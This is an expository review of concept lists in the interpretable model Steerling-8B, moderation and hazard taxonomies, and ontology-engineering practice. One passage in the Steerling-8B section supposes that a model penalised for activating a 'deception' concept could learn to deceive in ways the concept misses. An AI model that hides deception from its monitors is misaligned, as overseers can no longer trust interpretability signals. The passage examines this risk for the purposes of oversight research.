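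*Concept Flow Models* (2026) also responds to the problem, by including random phrases as a baseline. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes a measure, the number of effective concepts, that researchers use to limit leakage and compare models fairly. Limiting how many concepts a model can use makes sense, given how badly random phrases did when there were only 64 of them.

### Do the labels drive Steerling-8B?

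A forum user writing about Guide Labs' release of Steerling-8B suggested that training the model to match concept labels was an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it. A model trained this way may learn to produce reassuring signals without changing what it does. The user worried that Steerling-8B could look interpretable even if its concepts had no causal effect on its decisions, and asked specialists for their views.

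*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets out five conditions that an interpretable model should meet, and these address much of the objection.

| Condition | Requirement | Evidence for Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concepts are part of the calculation that produces the output | True by design |
| Agreement | A concept's contribution predicts what happens when someone edits it | Exact for edits to the final sum |
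| Validity | Training has prepared the model for such edits | Guide Labs added practice in the final stage |
| Interpretation | The semantic card accurately describes what the concept encodes | The naming study, and an average of 3.77 out of 5 when a language model compared cards with the words their concepts promote |
| Coverage | The concepts account for a stated share of the output | 87.6 percent, including unnamed concepts |

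The first two conditions show that the concepts have a causal effect, at least at the last step. In the toy example about savings, "risk" contributed 1.8 of the 5 points for the word "diversify". If a developer sets that concept to zero and keeps everything else fixed, including the residual, the score falls to 3.2. If the model recalculated the residual, the residual would grow by 1.8 and the score would still be 5.

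This exactness doesn't extend to the steering that Guide Labs tested. Adding an embedding to earlier layers also changes what later layers calculate, so developers can't predict the full effect from the contributions in the original answer and have to test it.

The fourth condition matters most to anyone governing the list, because a leaky concept can fully meet the first three. In Guide Labs' example, a concept called "sports" also carries information about gender, so its name would describe only part of what changes when someone turns it down. The average of 3.77 suggests that most names are roughly right, but it doesn't show whether any particular name is complete.

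A version of the random-words test would help here. Guide Labs could train a small model on shuffled concept labels and measure how much worse its text prediction and steering become. The trial runs listed in the paper don't include such a test.

The forum author's worry may apply more strongly to Guide Labs' suggestion for future work, rewarding models for which concepts they use to reach a decision. Suppose a developer penalised a model whenever a "deception" concept became active. The model might become more honest, or it might learn to deceive people in ways that the concept doesn't detect, and the concept's score would look equally good either way. Labelling passages by topic creates much less pressure of this kind.

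### Can people use the concepts to correct a model?

People have little control over a model, even one with accurate concepts, if they don't know when to intervene. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* tested this in two studies with 705 people recruited online. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and in the second, 342 people distinguished Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. The bird concepts, such as "striped chest", were easier to check than the email concepts, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone", which were partly a matter of opinion.

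The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups. The first had no help. The second saw the model's prediction, the third also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, and the fourth could change those concepts and see the prediction update. Everyone classified ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. Nobody was told whether their answers were correct. The most accurate people in each group won a £5 bonus.

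| Task | No help | Prediction | Prediction and concepts | Editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of help improved accuracy, with no significant difference between them overall. But when the model was wrong, people who saw the concepts and couldn't edit them got 68 percent of the emails right, compared with 55 percent for people who saw only the prediction. Perhaps seeing a doubtful reason made them less willing to accept the model's answer.

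For sparrows, only the two groups that saw the concepts were significantly more accurate than the unaided group. They weren't significantly more accurate than the group that saw only a prediction, though.

People tended to edit the concepts that the model had got wrong. In the sparrow study, they changed 33 percent of those concepts and 5 percent of the ones the model had got right. For emails, the figures were 22 and 9 percent. Editing was associated with better answers only for the birds, where people got 88 percent right when they changed at least one concept and 79 percent when they changed none. For emails, the difference was not significant.

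About a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did. Excluding them raised the accuracy of the sparrow group with editable concepts to 86 percent, which was significantly but only barely better than that of the group that saw only a prediction (p = 0.049). This comparison may overstate the benefit of editable concepts, because it removes the less engaged people from only one group. The researchers doubt that this explains the whole result, since removing the same kind of people from the email study made no comparable difference.

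Editing may also have made people more sceptical. Overall trust did not differ significantly, but in both studies, people who edited concepts agreed less strongly than people who saw only the system's predictions that it could beat a novice. That scepticism may be reasonable, since the model is wrong a fifth of the time. In the sparrow study, people with editable concepts were more confident in their own answers than people with no help.

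These were favourable conditions for a concept list. The list had only six concepts, and the researchers checked by hand that all six were visible in every bird photograph. Someone using Steerling-8B has to choose from about 33,000 concepts and can't check most of them by looking.

### When authority over the list is real

A committee in charge of a concept list has authority over a model if its decisions change the model's behavior in the way the concepts' names suggest. If the committee narrows the definition of abuse and the developer relabels the training text, the concept should stop responding to the excluded cases. Turning the concept down should then change answers about abuse and leave other answers mostly unchanged. But the image models that work equally well with concepts from Roman law would give mostly the same answers even if the committee replaced the entire list.

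People can also give a list of concepts authority by acting on its scores. Suppose a bank's model calculates a score for "financial irresponsibility" but barely uses it to predict who will repay a loan. If loan officers refuse everyone with a high score, the score still determines who gets a loan. Even if a committee carefully approved the definition, the score might mostly reflect whether applicants write in short, informal sentences. The loan officers would then be rejecting people for their writing style, a rule the committee never approved.

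## What do content-moderation categories show?

Social media companies also act on concept scores, but to decide what to do with posts instead of loans. Their *moderation taxonomies* list the kinds of content that people may not post, such as threats, hate speech and praise for terrorists. The companies have enforced these lists for years on an enormous number of posts, so there is much more evidence about how moderation categories go wrong than about how the concepts inside a model do.

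### From a rule to a deleted post

A moderation category usually begins as a rule in a company's policy. Staff define what breaks the rule, and people use that definition to label example posts. A classifier learns from the labels and gives each new post a score. The company then chooses the scores at which it will delete a post or send it to a human reviewer, weighing the risk of missing posts that break the rule against the risk of flagging posts that don't.

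A moderation category can change meaning between its public definition and the labelling of its training data. Since 2017, Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered Perspective API, a free service that scores comments for "toxicity" and at its peak handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is also likely to make people leave the discussion. But the people who labelled the training data could apply the label if a comment met only one of these two conditions, so the classifier learned a broader concept than the public definition describes.

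The scores are also easy to misread. Jigsaw adjusted them to a collection of comments of which half were toxic, and no real forum looks like that. Suppose that a score s is an accurate probability for the balanced collection, and that π is the share of comments on a particular forum that are toxic. If the forum's toxic and harmless comments otherwise resemble those in the collection, the chance that a comment with that score is toxic is

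p = sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π))

On a forum where 1 comment in 50 is toxic, the probability that a comment scored 0.9 is toxic is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or about 0.16. A moderator who deleted comments with this score would be wrong about five times out of six.

### Hazard lists for chatbots

AI developers use similar lists, called *hazard taxonomies*, to decide what a chatbot should refuse. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger et al., 2025) describes a benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons that tests chatbots on 12 hazards. Meta's Llama Guard is a classifier that checks the messages going into and out of a chatbot. Its first version had six categories, which *Llama Guard* (2023) calls a "sample taxonomy" because no standard one existed. *R-Judge* (2024) lists these six and the eleven categories of Llama Guard 2. The last column shows the categories in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations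 of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), a report on safety tests that may not reflect the company's whole policy.

| AILuminate | Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2 | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | Violence and hate; criminal planning | Violent crimes | Illicit/violent |
| Nonviolent crimes | Criminal planning; controlled substances | Non-violent crimes | Illicit/non-violent |
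| Indiscriminate weapons | Guns and illegal weapons | Indiscriminate weapons | – |
| Sex-related crimes | – | Sex-related crimes | Sexual/exploitative; sexual/illicit |
| Child sexual exploitation | – | Child sexual exploitation | Sexual/minors |
| Sexual content | Sexual content | Sexual content | – |
| Suicide and self-harm | Suicide and self-harm | Suicide and self-harm | Self-harm/intent; self-harm/instructions |
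| Hate | Violence and hate | Hate | Non-violent hate; hate/threatening |
| Privacy | – | Privacy | Personal data |
| Intellectual property | – | Intellectual property | – |
| Specialised advice | – | Specialised advice | – |
| Defamation | – | – | – |
| – | – | – | Harassment/threatening |
| – | – | – | Extremism |

A dash means the list has no category of that kind, though another category may cover some of the same content. AILuminate, for example, puts terrorism under violent crimes and threats under nonviolent crimes.

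MLCommons's AILuminate and Meta's Llama Guard 2 use almost the same categories, but this isn't independent evidence that the categories are the right ones, because Meta based Llama Guard 2's list on an early MLCommons draft and Meta employees were among AILuminate's main authors. Llama Guard 3 later added categories for defamation, elections and the misuse of tools that run code.

It is also hard to tell from the category names where the boundaries fall. Under AILuminate's rules, a chatbot can demean people for their job, politics or criminal record without this counting as hate. It can also make false and damaging claims about someone who died at least 25 years ago. Medical advice passes if it includes a disclaimer and fails otherwise, even if it is correct. Annotators must ignore whether the advice seems true, so a response that gives the wrong dose could pass if it includes a warning to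 see a doctor.

Sexual harassment counts as a sex-related crime, so a chatbot that tells a woman to take her manager's touching as a compliment should fail. But a response counts as a violation only if it enables, encourages or endorses the crime, and Ghosh and colleagues say annotators tend to mark truly ambiguous cases as benign. In 2025 MLCommons was considering a category for bias but didn't have one, so a chatbot could assume that every computer scientist is a man without lowering its score.

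MLCommons let anyone join the group that wrote the list, but most members were researchers and engineers. The group chose the hazards by consensus. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes an earlier version, which took ten weeks to write, and compares it with 17 other taxonomies. This is a sensible check, but it can reveal a missing hazard only if another taxonomy includes it. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) notes that the safety benchmarks it reviews were all built by choosing categories first and then finding prompts to match. It describes an alternative in which testers attack a model and create their own categories, which might turn up hazards that no committee had expected.

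### How toxicity scores treat dialect

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known evidence that a moderation category can penalise people for how they speak. The paper examines African American English, a dialect spoken by many African Americans and some other people. The toxicity classifier Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6 percent and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in the dialect, at 95 percent.

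Sap and colleagues also trained a classifier on about 25,000 labelled tweets. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, it wrongly flagged 46.3 percent of those in African American English and 9.0 percent of those in white-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher for African American English, at 94.3 percent compared with 87.5 percent, because annotators had labelled most of the tweets offensive, especially those in African American English. A classifier that applied the label freely was therefore usually right. A company that checked only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better for speakers of African American English.

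The labels themselves were part of the problem. In an experiment with 1,351 tweets, annotators who knew nothing about the author said in 42.5 percent of ratings that a tweet in African American English could offend someone. This fell to 33.1 percent when the researchers told them the dialect, and to 30.1 percent when they asked them to consider the author's likely race. About three-quarters of the annotators were white, so a different group might have answered differently from the start.

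Newer classifiers still have this bias. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested a widely used open model and found that it scored African American English 1.8 times higher for toxicity on average and 8.8 times higher for "identity hate".

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that classifiers both flag harmless dialect and miss real abuse because they judge a message by its words instead of by what it does. A stranger who tells a 13-year-old "don't tell your mum about our chats" may be grooming the child, while an older brother who sends the same message may be planning a surprise present. Sabadin and colleagues tested how well five open systems could tell harmful messages from harmless lookalikes in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than a single native speaker. The more capable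 systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with the Latin alphabet, so the gap between languages grew. Sabadin and colleagues haven't yet tested whether a system that judged behaviour would be fairer.

Researchers can't fully explain Perspective's biases because Jigsaw never documented who labelled its data. Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering the versions, and the retraining changed which texts counted as "toxic". When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, 49 percent fewer counted as toxic, and the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark changed. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will close on 31 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to repeat the measurements. Hartmann and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so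 that researchers can still study the old results.

### Four years to change the rule on one word

In 2023, Meta asked its Oversight Board, a body it had set up to review its moderation decisions, about the Arabic word "shaheed". The usual English translation is "martyr", but people also use the word for victims of crimes and accidents, and some families use it as a name. Meta treated it as praise whenever someone applied it to a person on the company's list of dangerous individuals, even in a news report. Users can't see that list, but it includes at least everyone on certain US government lists, so the US government partly determined what Meta counted as praise.

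Meta banned posts that called people it had designated as dangerous "shaheed", and it told the Oversight Board that the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. Meta began to reconsider the rule in 2020 but couldn't agree on a new one. In *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* (2024), the Board found that the ban restricted far too much speech, particularly by Arabic speakers. It said Meta should remove such a post only if it broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement about using or carrying one, or a reference to an event Meta had designated, such as a terrorist attack. Even then, Meta should allow news reports, neutral discussion and condemnation.

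Meta had proposed six signals. It tested the Board's three on real posts, found that they caught the most potentially harmful content, and agreed in July 2024 to adopt them, according to Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)*. CyberWell's *Shaheed* argues that the looser rule could let prohibited content stay online. Respondents to the Board's public consultation weren't very representative of the people the rule affected. Of 101 comments, 72 came from the United States and Canada and 15 from the Middle East and North Africa, though the Board also held regional meetings.

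Meta had to change its classifiers as well as the written rule. It trains them on reviewers' decisions, and years of decisions under the old rule had presumably led them to treat "shaheed" as a violation. The Board asked Meta to publish its classifiers' accuracy in a form that people could compare across languages or regions. Meta declined, so outsiders can't easily check whether the classifiers follow the new rule in Arabic.

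Meta changed its hate speech policy much faster. In January 2025 it renamed the policy "Hateful Conduct" and dropped several prohibitions. The policy still banned calling people mentally ill because of their race or religion, but it now allowed calling them mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation, which could have broken the rules a week earlier. Meta justified the exception by citing political and religious debate.

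In April 2025, the Oversight Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily, outside its usual procedure, and without saying whether it had first assessed their effect on human rights. It also asked Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from the policy. But a majority of the Board upheld Meta's decision to leave up two videos about transgender people that users had reported. The Board can overrule Meta on individual posts, but its advice on policy isn't binding.

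### A taxonomy set by a regulator

The European Union has written its own moderation taxonomy. Under its Digital Services Act, online platforms must send a statement of reasons for every moderation decision to a public database. Each statement must use one of 17 categories, of which 14 name a kind of harmful or illegal content, such as "violence" or "animal welfare", and three are catch-alls. The database leaves out the post for privacy reasons, so the category is often the best clue to what the platform objected to.

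*Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) reviews earlier studies of how platforms fill in the database. Platforms rarely use the optional fields, and their written explanations are often formulaic. In one study, nearly half of the platforms gave no useful information beyond the compulsory label. Another study, *Automated Transparency* (2024), estimated that over 99.8 percent of statements cite the platform's own terms instead of a law. The database records the grounds for a decision and its category in separate fields, so a platform can remove a post under its own terms and still file it under "violence". Ranucci and colleagues sometimes conflate the two, treating platforms that cite their own terms as if they had chosen a catch-all category.

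Platforms may prefer vague labels because they take less effort or carry less legal risk. Ranucci and colleagues think the design of the list also encourages vagueness. One catch-all label, "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", can be used in place of the named categories because it is nearly always true. For example, anyone who breaks a platform's rule against scams has also violated its terms. The label also has a subcategory for age restrictions, which "protection of minors" covers too.

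Ranucci and colleagues tested the categories by having GPT-4.1 match them to 447 policy documents from 31 online services. A catch-all category received 21.4 percent of the matches, more than any named category. But the researcher who checked a sample agreed with only about 30 percent of the model's matches, and with 12 percent of those for the catch-all. The overlap in the official definitions is therefore better evidence than the model's matches.

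Using the same list for every service also causes problems. Wikipedia's rules seemed to fit only two of the 14 named categories, and a marketplace that suspends a seller for failing to verify their identity has no suitable category. "Cyber violence against women" is separate from "cyber violence", but platforms tend to write their rules in gender-neutral language, so a rule often doesn't show which label to use. Ranucci and colleagues would keep a shared core, add categories for particular kinds of service, and require platforms to state what kind of rule they had enforced. Platforms would still be partly comparable, but they would have more to fill in.

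### Classifiers that read the policy

A platform that finds a shared list of categories too crude can now define its own without training a new classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier isn't given the policy and has to infer it from labelled examples. Gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models, takes a written policy and the content as input and determines whether the policy applies. A gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating and change what counts as cheating by editing a sentence in the policy. A charity and a hospital could use the same model with different definitions of abuse.

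This flexibility reduces accuracy and takes more computing power. OpenAI tested the models with several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. The larger model was correct 46.3 percent of the time, and GPT-5 was correct 43.2 percent of the time. The test is strict, since a model that was right 86 percent of the time on each of five unrelated policies would get all five right only 47 percent of the time. Newer models probably do better. But OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that reading the policy for every post is slow and takes a lot of computing power.

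A written policy also can't determine every meaning. The model learned what counts as an "insult" from its training data, so a bias against a dialect could remain after any number of edits to the policy. *GSPR* (2025) warns that existing safety classifiers may also misunderstand unfamiliar kinds of rules, such as those on academic integrity. Hartmann and colleagues add that this approach lets whoever writes the prompt choose the definition, and that developers track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked its models.

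### From posts to models

A moderation category decides what happens to a post, while a concept in a legible-by-design model can affect anything the model writes. Someone whose post disappears may notice and complain, and in the EU the platform has to give a reason. A badly defined concept might slightly change the wording of millions of answers without any reader knowing. A company can also apply a new moderation rule to the next post, at least through human reviewers, but Guide Labs would have to train Steerling-8B further to redefine one of its known concepts. The history of moderation is therefore a better guide to how people will disagree about a concept list than to how much damage a bad concept would do.

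The two uses aren't entirely separate, because developers have used moderation scores to choose training data. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Google and DeepMind used Perspective to remove "toxic" text from theirs. Perspective wrongly flags African American English and writing by LGBTQ people more often, so this filter removes more harmless text of both kinds, and the resulting models may understand such text less well. Researchers then used Perspective to grade language models for toxicity, but they couldn't tell from those scores what the filter had wrongly removed.

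A similar bias appears later in training, when developers use *reward models* to score a chatbot's answers and teach it which ones people prefer. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models matched human preferences about 4 percentage points less often for African American English than for mainstream white English. The reward models also steered conversations towards mainstream white English, even when the user wrote in African American English. A user whose comment Perspective wrongly flagged could ask the website to restore it, but people whose writing a filter removed from the training data had no decision to appeal.

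## What have ontology engineers learned about shared vocabularies?

Every company can write its own moderation categories or list of concepts, but the lists are hard to compare or combine. Ontology engineers have worked on this problem since the early 1990s. They build vocabularies that separate organisations use to exchange data, so they have had to learn how to define terms for people they don't know and how to change those terms later.

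### Agreeing on as little as possible

Gruber (1993) wrote *Toward Principles for the Design of Ontologies Used for Knowledge Sharing* because he wanted programs written by different teams to share information. He described an ontology as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization", a written account of the things and relationships that a program assumes. He thought engineers should judge an ontology by whether it serves its purpose, and proposed five criteria for doing so.

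| Criterion | What the builder should do |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Define terms objectively, and in formal logic where possible |
| Coherence | Make sure that nothing implied by the definitions contradicts them or the examples |
| Extendibility | Let users add specialised terms without changing the existing ones |
| Minimal encoding bias | Keep the convenience of the software out of the definitions |
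| Minimal ontological commitment | Make as few claims about the world as the shared task allows |

Gruber's example is a vocabulary for engineering measurements. His first version defines a physical quantity as a number in a particular computer format and one of seven units, such as the metre or the kilogram. The number format is an encoding bias, because the length of a railway track doesn't depend on how a computer stores it. The fixed list of units requires too much agreement. An engineer who works in feet couldn't use the vocabulary, even though she agrees with everyone else about what length is. Gruber's second version accepts any real number and lets users define their own units.

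Minimal commitment still calls for precise definitions. Gruber advised builders to make few distinctions but define each one as tightly as they can. Guide Labs could improve the "Abundance mindset" entry in FineWeb Atlas by dropping the claim that the belief fosters a positive outlook. The entry would still apply to the same passages, and people who think the belief is naive could use it too.

Gruber also pointed out that a shared ontology guarantees consistency but not completeness. Two programs that use "length" the same way can exchange lengths, but they may have no term for temperature. Haghighi and colleagues trace the popularity of the word "ontology" in AI to Gruber, and quote his premise that for an AI system, what exists is whatever it can represent. The premise is reasonable for exchanging measurements, but it makes omissions easy to overlook.

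### Questions that the vocabulary must answer

A builder who wants to make as few claims as the task allows has to know what the task is. Michael Grüninger and Mark Fox suggested writing it down as *competency questions*, questions the finished vocabulary must be able to answer. The University of Toronto's *Enterprise Modelling Methodology* sets out their procedure. The builder describes situations in which people will use the ontology, lists the questions that arise in them, defines terms in logic, and rewrites the questions using only those terms. If a question can't be rewritten this way, the vocabulary is incomplete.

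Suppose a charity wants to use FineWeb Atlas to sort messages from people asking for help. It might want to count messages that describe abuse by a carer, abuse by a partner, and controlling behaviour without violence. The charity couldn't use the concept "Abuse in relationships" to count the first two separately because it covers both, and the concept is a poor guide to the third because its description focuses on bodily harm. The charity could find these gaps in an afternoon, but Guide Labs' naming study didn't look for them.

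The answer depends on who writes the questions, though. A hospital that wanted to count injuries might be satisfied with the same concept.

Language models can now write competency questions too. *A Comparative Study of Competency Question Elicitation Methods from Ontology Requirements* (Alharbi, Tamma and colleagues, 2025) compared questions from engineers, templates and language models for a cultural heritage project, rating them on qualities such as relevance and ambiguity. *Bench4KE* (Lippolis, Ragagni and colleagues, 2025) collected questions from four real projects as a standard for testing question generators. *CQ4OE* (2026) tests the next step, in which a model turns the questions into an ontology. It uses 118 questions from six existing ontologies to test whole ontologies and another 99 to test individual terms.

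These benchmarks should make the tools easier to compare. But their standards come from what earlier engineers wrote, so a model would probably get little credit for generating an important question that the engineers forgot.

### Why "student" can't stand above "person"

Nicola Guarino and Christopher Welty developed OntoClean, a method for finding mistakes in hierarchies of categories. As *Evaluating Ontological Decisions with Ontoclean* explains, putting one category under another means every member of the narrower category must also belong to the broader one. Engineers using OntoClean check this by asking whether a thing could leave a category and still exist.

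- A category is *rigid* if none of its members could stop belonging to it. "Person" is usually rigid.
- A category is *anti-rigid* if every member could stop belonging to it. "Student" is anti-rigid.
- An anti-rigid category can't stand above a rigid one.

Suppose a university's database contains only students, and an engineer puts "person" under "student". Maria is a person and can't stop being one. If every person must be a student, she can't stop being a student either, but she graduates in June. The engineer has to put "student" under "person" instead. The same test shows that "engine" doesn't belong under "car part", since an engine that a mechanic moves from a car to a boat is still an engine but no longer a car part.

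The test can catch mistakes that the data doesn't reveal. Everyone in the university's database is a student, so no record contradicts the engineer's hierarchy. But someone must first decide which categories are rigid. If women are partly defined by their subordinate social position, as Haslanger proposed, "woman" is anti-rigid, because a woman could stop being one if her society changed. Someone who defines women biologically would probably call the category rigid. OntoClean can check a hierarchy based on either definition for contradictions, but it can't determine which definition to use.

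It also applies only to hierarchies in which each category is a kind of the one above it. FineWeb Atlas files abortion under political science as a subject heading, which doesn't imply that abortion is a kind of political science.

### Should an ontology describe reality or people's concepts?

The philosopher Barry Smith thought Gruber was wrong to make concepts the subject of ontologies. *Beyond Concepts* (Smith, 2004) argued that if an ontology only specifies people's concepts, it is hard to say what makes one ontology better than another, since people have concepts of alien implant removal as well as of cells. Smith wanted scientific ontologies to represent *universals*, the repeatable features that all whales or all enzymes have in common. An ontology would then be good if its terms corresponded to something real.

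Gruber judged ontologies by their fitness for purpose. But an ontology of astrology could meet that standard if astrologers found it useful, which is roughly what worried Smith.

Smith's approach shaped the Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), a small set of very general categories under which many biomedical vocabularies place their terms. *The Common Core Ontologies* (2024) summarises its commitments: ontologies should describe reality, experts are the best guide to it, and both ontologies and experts can be wrong.

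Merrill (2010) agreed with many of Smith's criticisms of older medical vocabularies and saw merit in some of his proposals, but argued that none of them followed from Smith's realism or required it. Smith and Ceusters, in *Ontological realism* (2010), replied that their realism was a method and not a doctrine. They said builders should work on the assumption that their terms refer to real types, knowing that some may not, because this gives separate teams something in common to check their work against. They added that even someone who doesn't believe in universals could get the full practical benefit, which seems to concede much of Merrill's point.

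The method can also hide choices. Lord and Stevens (2010), in *Adding a Little Reality to Building Ontologies for Biology*, give the example of colour, which can be described as a mix of red, green and blue, as on most computer screens, as a mix of printing inks, or by hue, saturation and brightness. PATO, an ontology of qualities built on realist principles, adopted the third system. Lord and Stevens think the choice was defensible but arbitrary, and complain that the documentation presented colour as simply real and didn't explain the choice. Anyone with data in another system has to convert it and may lose information. Lord and Stevens would prefer an ontology in which the choice of system is explicit.

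In *Realism for scientific ontologies*, Dumontier and Hoehndorf object to BFO's requirement that every category have real members, because scientists need to communicate about things whose existence is hard to prove. Physicists, for instance, used the term "Higgs boson" for decades before they detected one. A language model needs concepts for an even wider range of things, because people also write about things that don't exist at all. *What is an Ontology?* (2018) notes that a realist couldn't build an ontology of unicorn anatomy. But a model that writes children's stories may well need a concept for unicorn horns.

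The two sides disagree less than they seem to about the most disputed concepts. Smith accepted that law, commerce and public administration deal with products of human agreement. "Extremist" and "family" are such products, so a realist wouldn't expect them to be natural kinds like gold. *The Common Core Ontologies* also counts concepts themselves as part of reality. A realist could therefore include "extremism, as the British government defined it in 2024", since it is a fact that the government defined it that way. That would be more honest than an entry called "extremism" that doesn't say whose definition it uses.

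### How the Gene Ontology changes its terms

The Gene Ontology is a vocabulary for what genes do. Biologists attach its terms to particular genes, and each attachment is called an *annotation*. The Gene Ontology belongs to the OBO Foundry, a collection of more than 150 active biomedical ontologies that share common rules. Jackson, Matentzoglu and colleagues (2021) report in *OBO Foundry in 2021* that volunteers run the Foundry and discuss changes to its rules on a public website where anyone can comment.

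Each term has a permanent identifier, such as GO:0003700, separate from its name. Editors can correct the wording of a definition, but if a change would make the term refer to different things, they must create a new term with a new identifier. The OBO Foundry's *Principle: Stability of Term Meaning* gives the example of "phosphoprotein". Finding 2,000 more phosphoproteins doesn't change the term, because its definition already covered them. OBO Foundry (2025) announced this rule in its June newsletter, so even a well-run project took many years to write it down.

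When editors retire a term, they keep it in the ontology with its definition, put "obsolete" in front of its name, and remove its links to other terms. They should also point to a replacement, and *Keep terms up-to-date* explains the two ways to do this. "Replaced by" means software can safely move the old annotations to the new term. "Consider" lists several possible replacements, and a person has to choose among them.

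Under the OBO Foundry's *Principle: Notification of Changes*, editors should announce major changes at least seven days before a release, which gives users a chance to object before the changes take effect. Under the Foundry's draft *Principle: Maintenance*, editors may leave out a scientifically disputed term, or adopt one view and note the dispute. They can tentatively assume a consensus if several independent laboratories agree over a year and less than 10 percent of published opinions dissent. This might work for proteins, but for a concept such as disability, the dissenters could be the people the concept describes.

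*The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports how much the vocabulary changed between November 2022 and July 2025. The last column compares the number of retired terms with the number of terms in November 2022.

| Part of the ontology | Terms in 2025 | Added | Retired | Share retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a molecule does | 10,155 | 359 | 1,483 | 13% |
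| Where it does it | 4,052 | 103 | 90 | 2% |
| The wider process | 25,699 | 306 | 2,600 | 9% |
| Total | 39,906 | 768 | 4,173 | 10% |

Editors retired most of the terms because they were redundant or too vague, the result of years of adding terms whenever somebody asked for one. If Steerling-8B's list changed at the same rate, Guide Labs would retire more than 3,000 known concepts in under three years. The true rate could be higher, since a language model's list covers politics and slang as well as cell biology.

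The Gene Ontology stopped merging pairs of terms in 2022 and now retires one term in favour of the other. According to the documentation for INCATools, a set of software tools for ontologies, merging loses information about the term that disappears. Atlas merged almost half of its named clusters.

Jackson and colleagues admit that many of the Foundry's ontologies break many of its principles. The Foundry now runs automated checks, but these mostly test form. For example, the software checks whether an ontology keeps up with science by looking at the date of its latest release.

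Language models have begun to help maintain ontologies. In one evaluation that Aleksander and colleagues describe, a model wrote some definitions that were plausible but subtly wrong, and only the more expert curators noticed. This is a reason to be cautious about Guide Labs' naming study, whose annotators sometimes judged words from unfamiliar technical fields. The Gene Ontology team has since deployed an AI agent that researches and creates terms. Separate software checks the agent's changes for logical errors, which should catch contradictions but not false definitions that are logically consistent. The team is still evaluating the agent.

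### Sharing terms without agreeing on them

Biologists can often wait for more evidence, but people who disagree about disability may never reach a consensus. Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, deals with contradictions by dividing its knowledge into *microtheories*. Each one is a context with its own assumptions. Researchers write

ist(c, p)

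to mean that statement p is true in context c. Cyc could hold both of these:

ist(disability law, deafness is a disability)

ist(signing community, deafness is not a disability)

The statements in the two contexts don't conflict unless a third context inherits from both. Someone still has to decide which context applies when a deaf person asks about getting an interpreter. Steerling-8B has no such contexts. Each known concept has one embedding, which the model uses in every conversation, so a developer who wanted two versions of "disability" would have to train two concepts.

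Another approach is to let each group keep its own vocabulary and record which terms correspond. Smith and Ceusters prefer agreement in advance, as scientists did with units of measurement, but mapping is often the only option once several vocabularies exist. Some mappings lose information. The United Nations' "Reproductive Freedom" replaces two different terms, so an archive that converted its labels to it couldn't convert them back. Errors also build up. If two mappings are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a label that passes through both has an 81 percent chance of being mapped correctly both times.

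Mappings need upkeep as well. Aleksander and colleagues updated more than 2,000 links between the Gene Ontology and outside databases. Some of these links were ambiguous or pointed to retired entries. Software now checks that each link leads to a valid entry, but not that the two linked entries mean the same thing.

Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer found that people can work together with even less agreement. In 1989 they described how amateur collectors and professional scientists built up a zoology museum in Berkeley, using the same specimens, maps and field notes for different purposes. They called these *boundary objects*, things flexible enough for each group's needs but stable enough for everyone to recognise. A broad concept of abuse could work this way, with a charity and a hospital each adding a narrower definition. But Isto Huvila, who studied archaeological reports, argued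 that making a boundary object always involves some exercise of power. In the abuse example, whoever writes the broad definition decides what the others can narrow.

### Splitting one concept in two

Suppose a developer has trained a model like Steerling-8B with "Abuse in relationships" as a known concept, and the charity then persuades them to split it into "abuse by a carer" and "abuse by a partner". An editor at the Gene Ontology would retire the old term, create two new ones and list both under "consider". The developer can edit the concept list in the same way in a few minutes, but that won't change the trained model.

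The labels have to be revised first. An old label doesn't record which kind of abuse a passage describes, so somebody has to reread the passage. The Gene Ontology's editors faced a similar task when they replaced general terms for binding to histones, the proteins that DNA wraps around, with more specific ones. Curators reviewed over 2,000 annotations by hand. *A compendium of human gene functions derived from evolutionary modelling* describes a related project in which software deals with retired terms each month, but people have to work out where new ones apply.

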